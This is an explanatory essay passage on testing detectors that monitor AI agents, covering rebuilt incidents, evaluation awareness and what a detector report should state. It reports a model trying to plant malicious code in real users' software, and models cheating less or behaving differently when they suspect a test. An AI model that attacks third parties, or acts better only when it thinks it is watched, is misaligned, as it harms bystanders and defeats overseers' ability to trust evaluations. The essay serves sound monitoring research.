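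Researchers can get more sessions from one incident by recreating it. During a security exercise at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software used by real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model again in simulated copies of the exercise. As in the original, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

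They were studying the agent, not a detector, but the same method could produce hundreds of sessions for testing a detector. Those sessions would still all count as a single kind of harm. The targets in a rebuilt incident also really are simulated, and the model may notice this.

### When the agent suspects a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test covered in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

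An agent that suspects a test may behave well, which leaves few dangerous sessions to try the detector on. Or it may misbehave more openly than usual because it thinks nothing is real. If it also writes about its suspicion, a detector can do well in the test by picking up those remarks, or their traces in the activations, and then fail in real use, where the agent makes no such remarks.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A false description of what was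 measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a clear effect from a single added line, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. It cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1 only went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The two results may also be compatible, because the line hints at what the test is for, as well as revealing that it is a test.

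A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behavior without appearing in the text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's readings of its models' internals during behavioral audits, which connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

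Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness was the reason.

An agent may suspect that it is being tested, and a detector may react to that suspicion instead of the dangerous action. Engineers can check for this by including harmless sessions from the same test environment, in which the agent is just as suspicious. A detector that reacts to the suspicion will produce false alarms on those sessions. This check doesn't reveal how the agent would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real.

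### What a sound report would state

A report on a detector should first identify which version the engineers tested, when they froze it, and what data they used to train it and set its threshold. It should list each kind of harm in the test beside the most similar kind in the training data, and explain how the test sessions were produced. It should also include the number of other versions the engineers tried on the same sessions.

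Evaluators should report each substitute's results separately, because the results support different claims. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) takes this approach to alignment in general. It treats fixed tests for known risks, monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits as complementary, and explains where each falls short.

For a made-up detector, the core of a report might read like this:

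> We froze the detector on March 1. It then caught all 300 sessions from ten kinds of harm that we had kept out of its development. With 95% confidence, its miss rate for new kinds drawn from the same pool is below 26%. It caught two of the three incidents since the freeze. It raised false alarms on 0.5% of 20,000 ordinary sessions from our own agents. If one session in 10,000 is dangerous, at best about one alarm in 50 will be real.

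The false-alarm rate has to come from the same threshold as the miss rate, and the assumed share of dangerous sessions should be explicit.

The detector's coverage also matters. If a monitor runs on only 80% of dangerous sessions and catches 99% of those, it misses about 21% overall. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check specific claims about each company's monitors, including that they cover every internal use of its agents, would detect an agent running out of control, and are themselves trustworthy.

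Test results also go out of date. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A test report should therefore name the agent models it covers, and the company should repeat the tests when it replaces those models. The report should also list the harms that the detector cannot detect, such as the deletion of a last backup when the record doesn't show how many copies exist.
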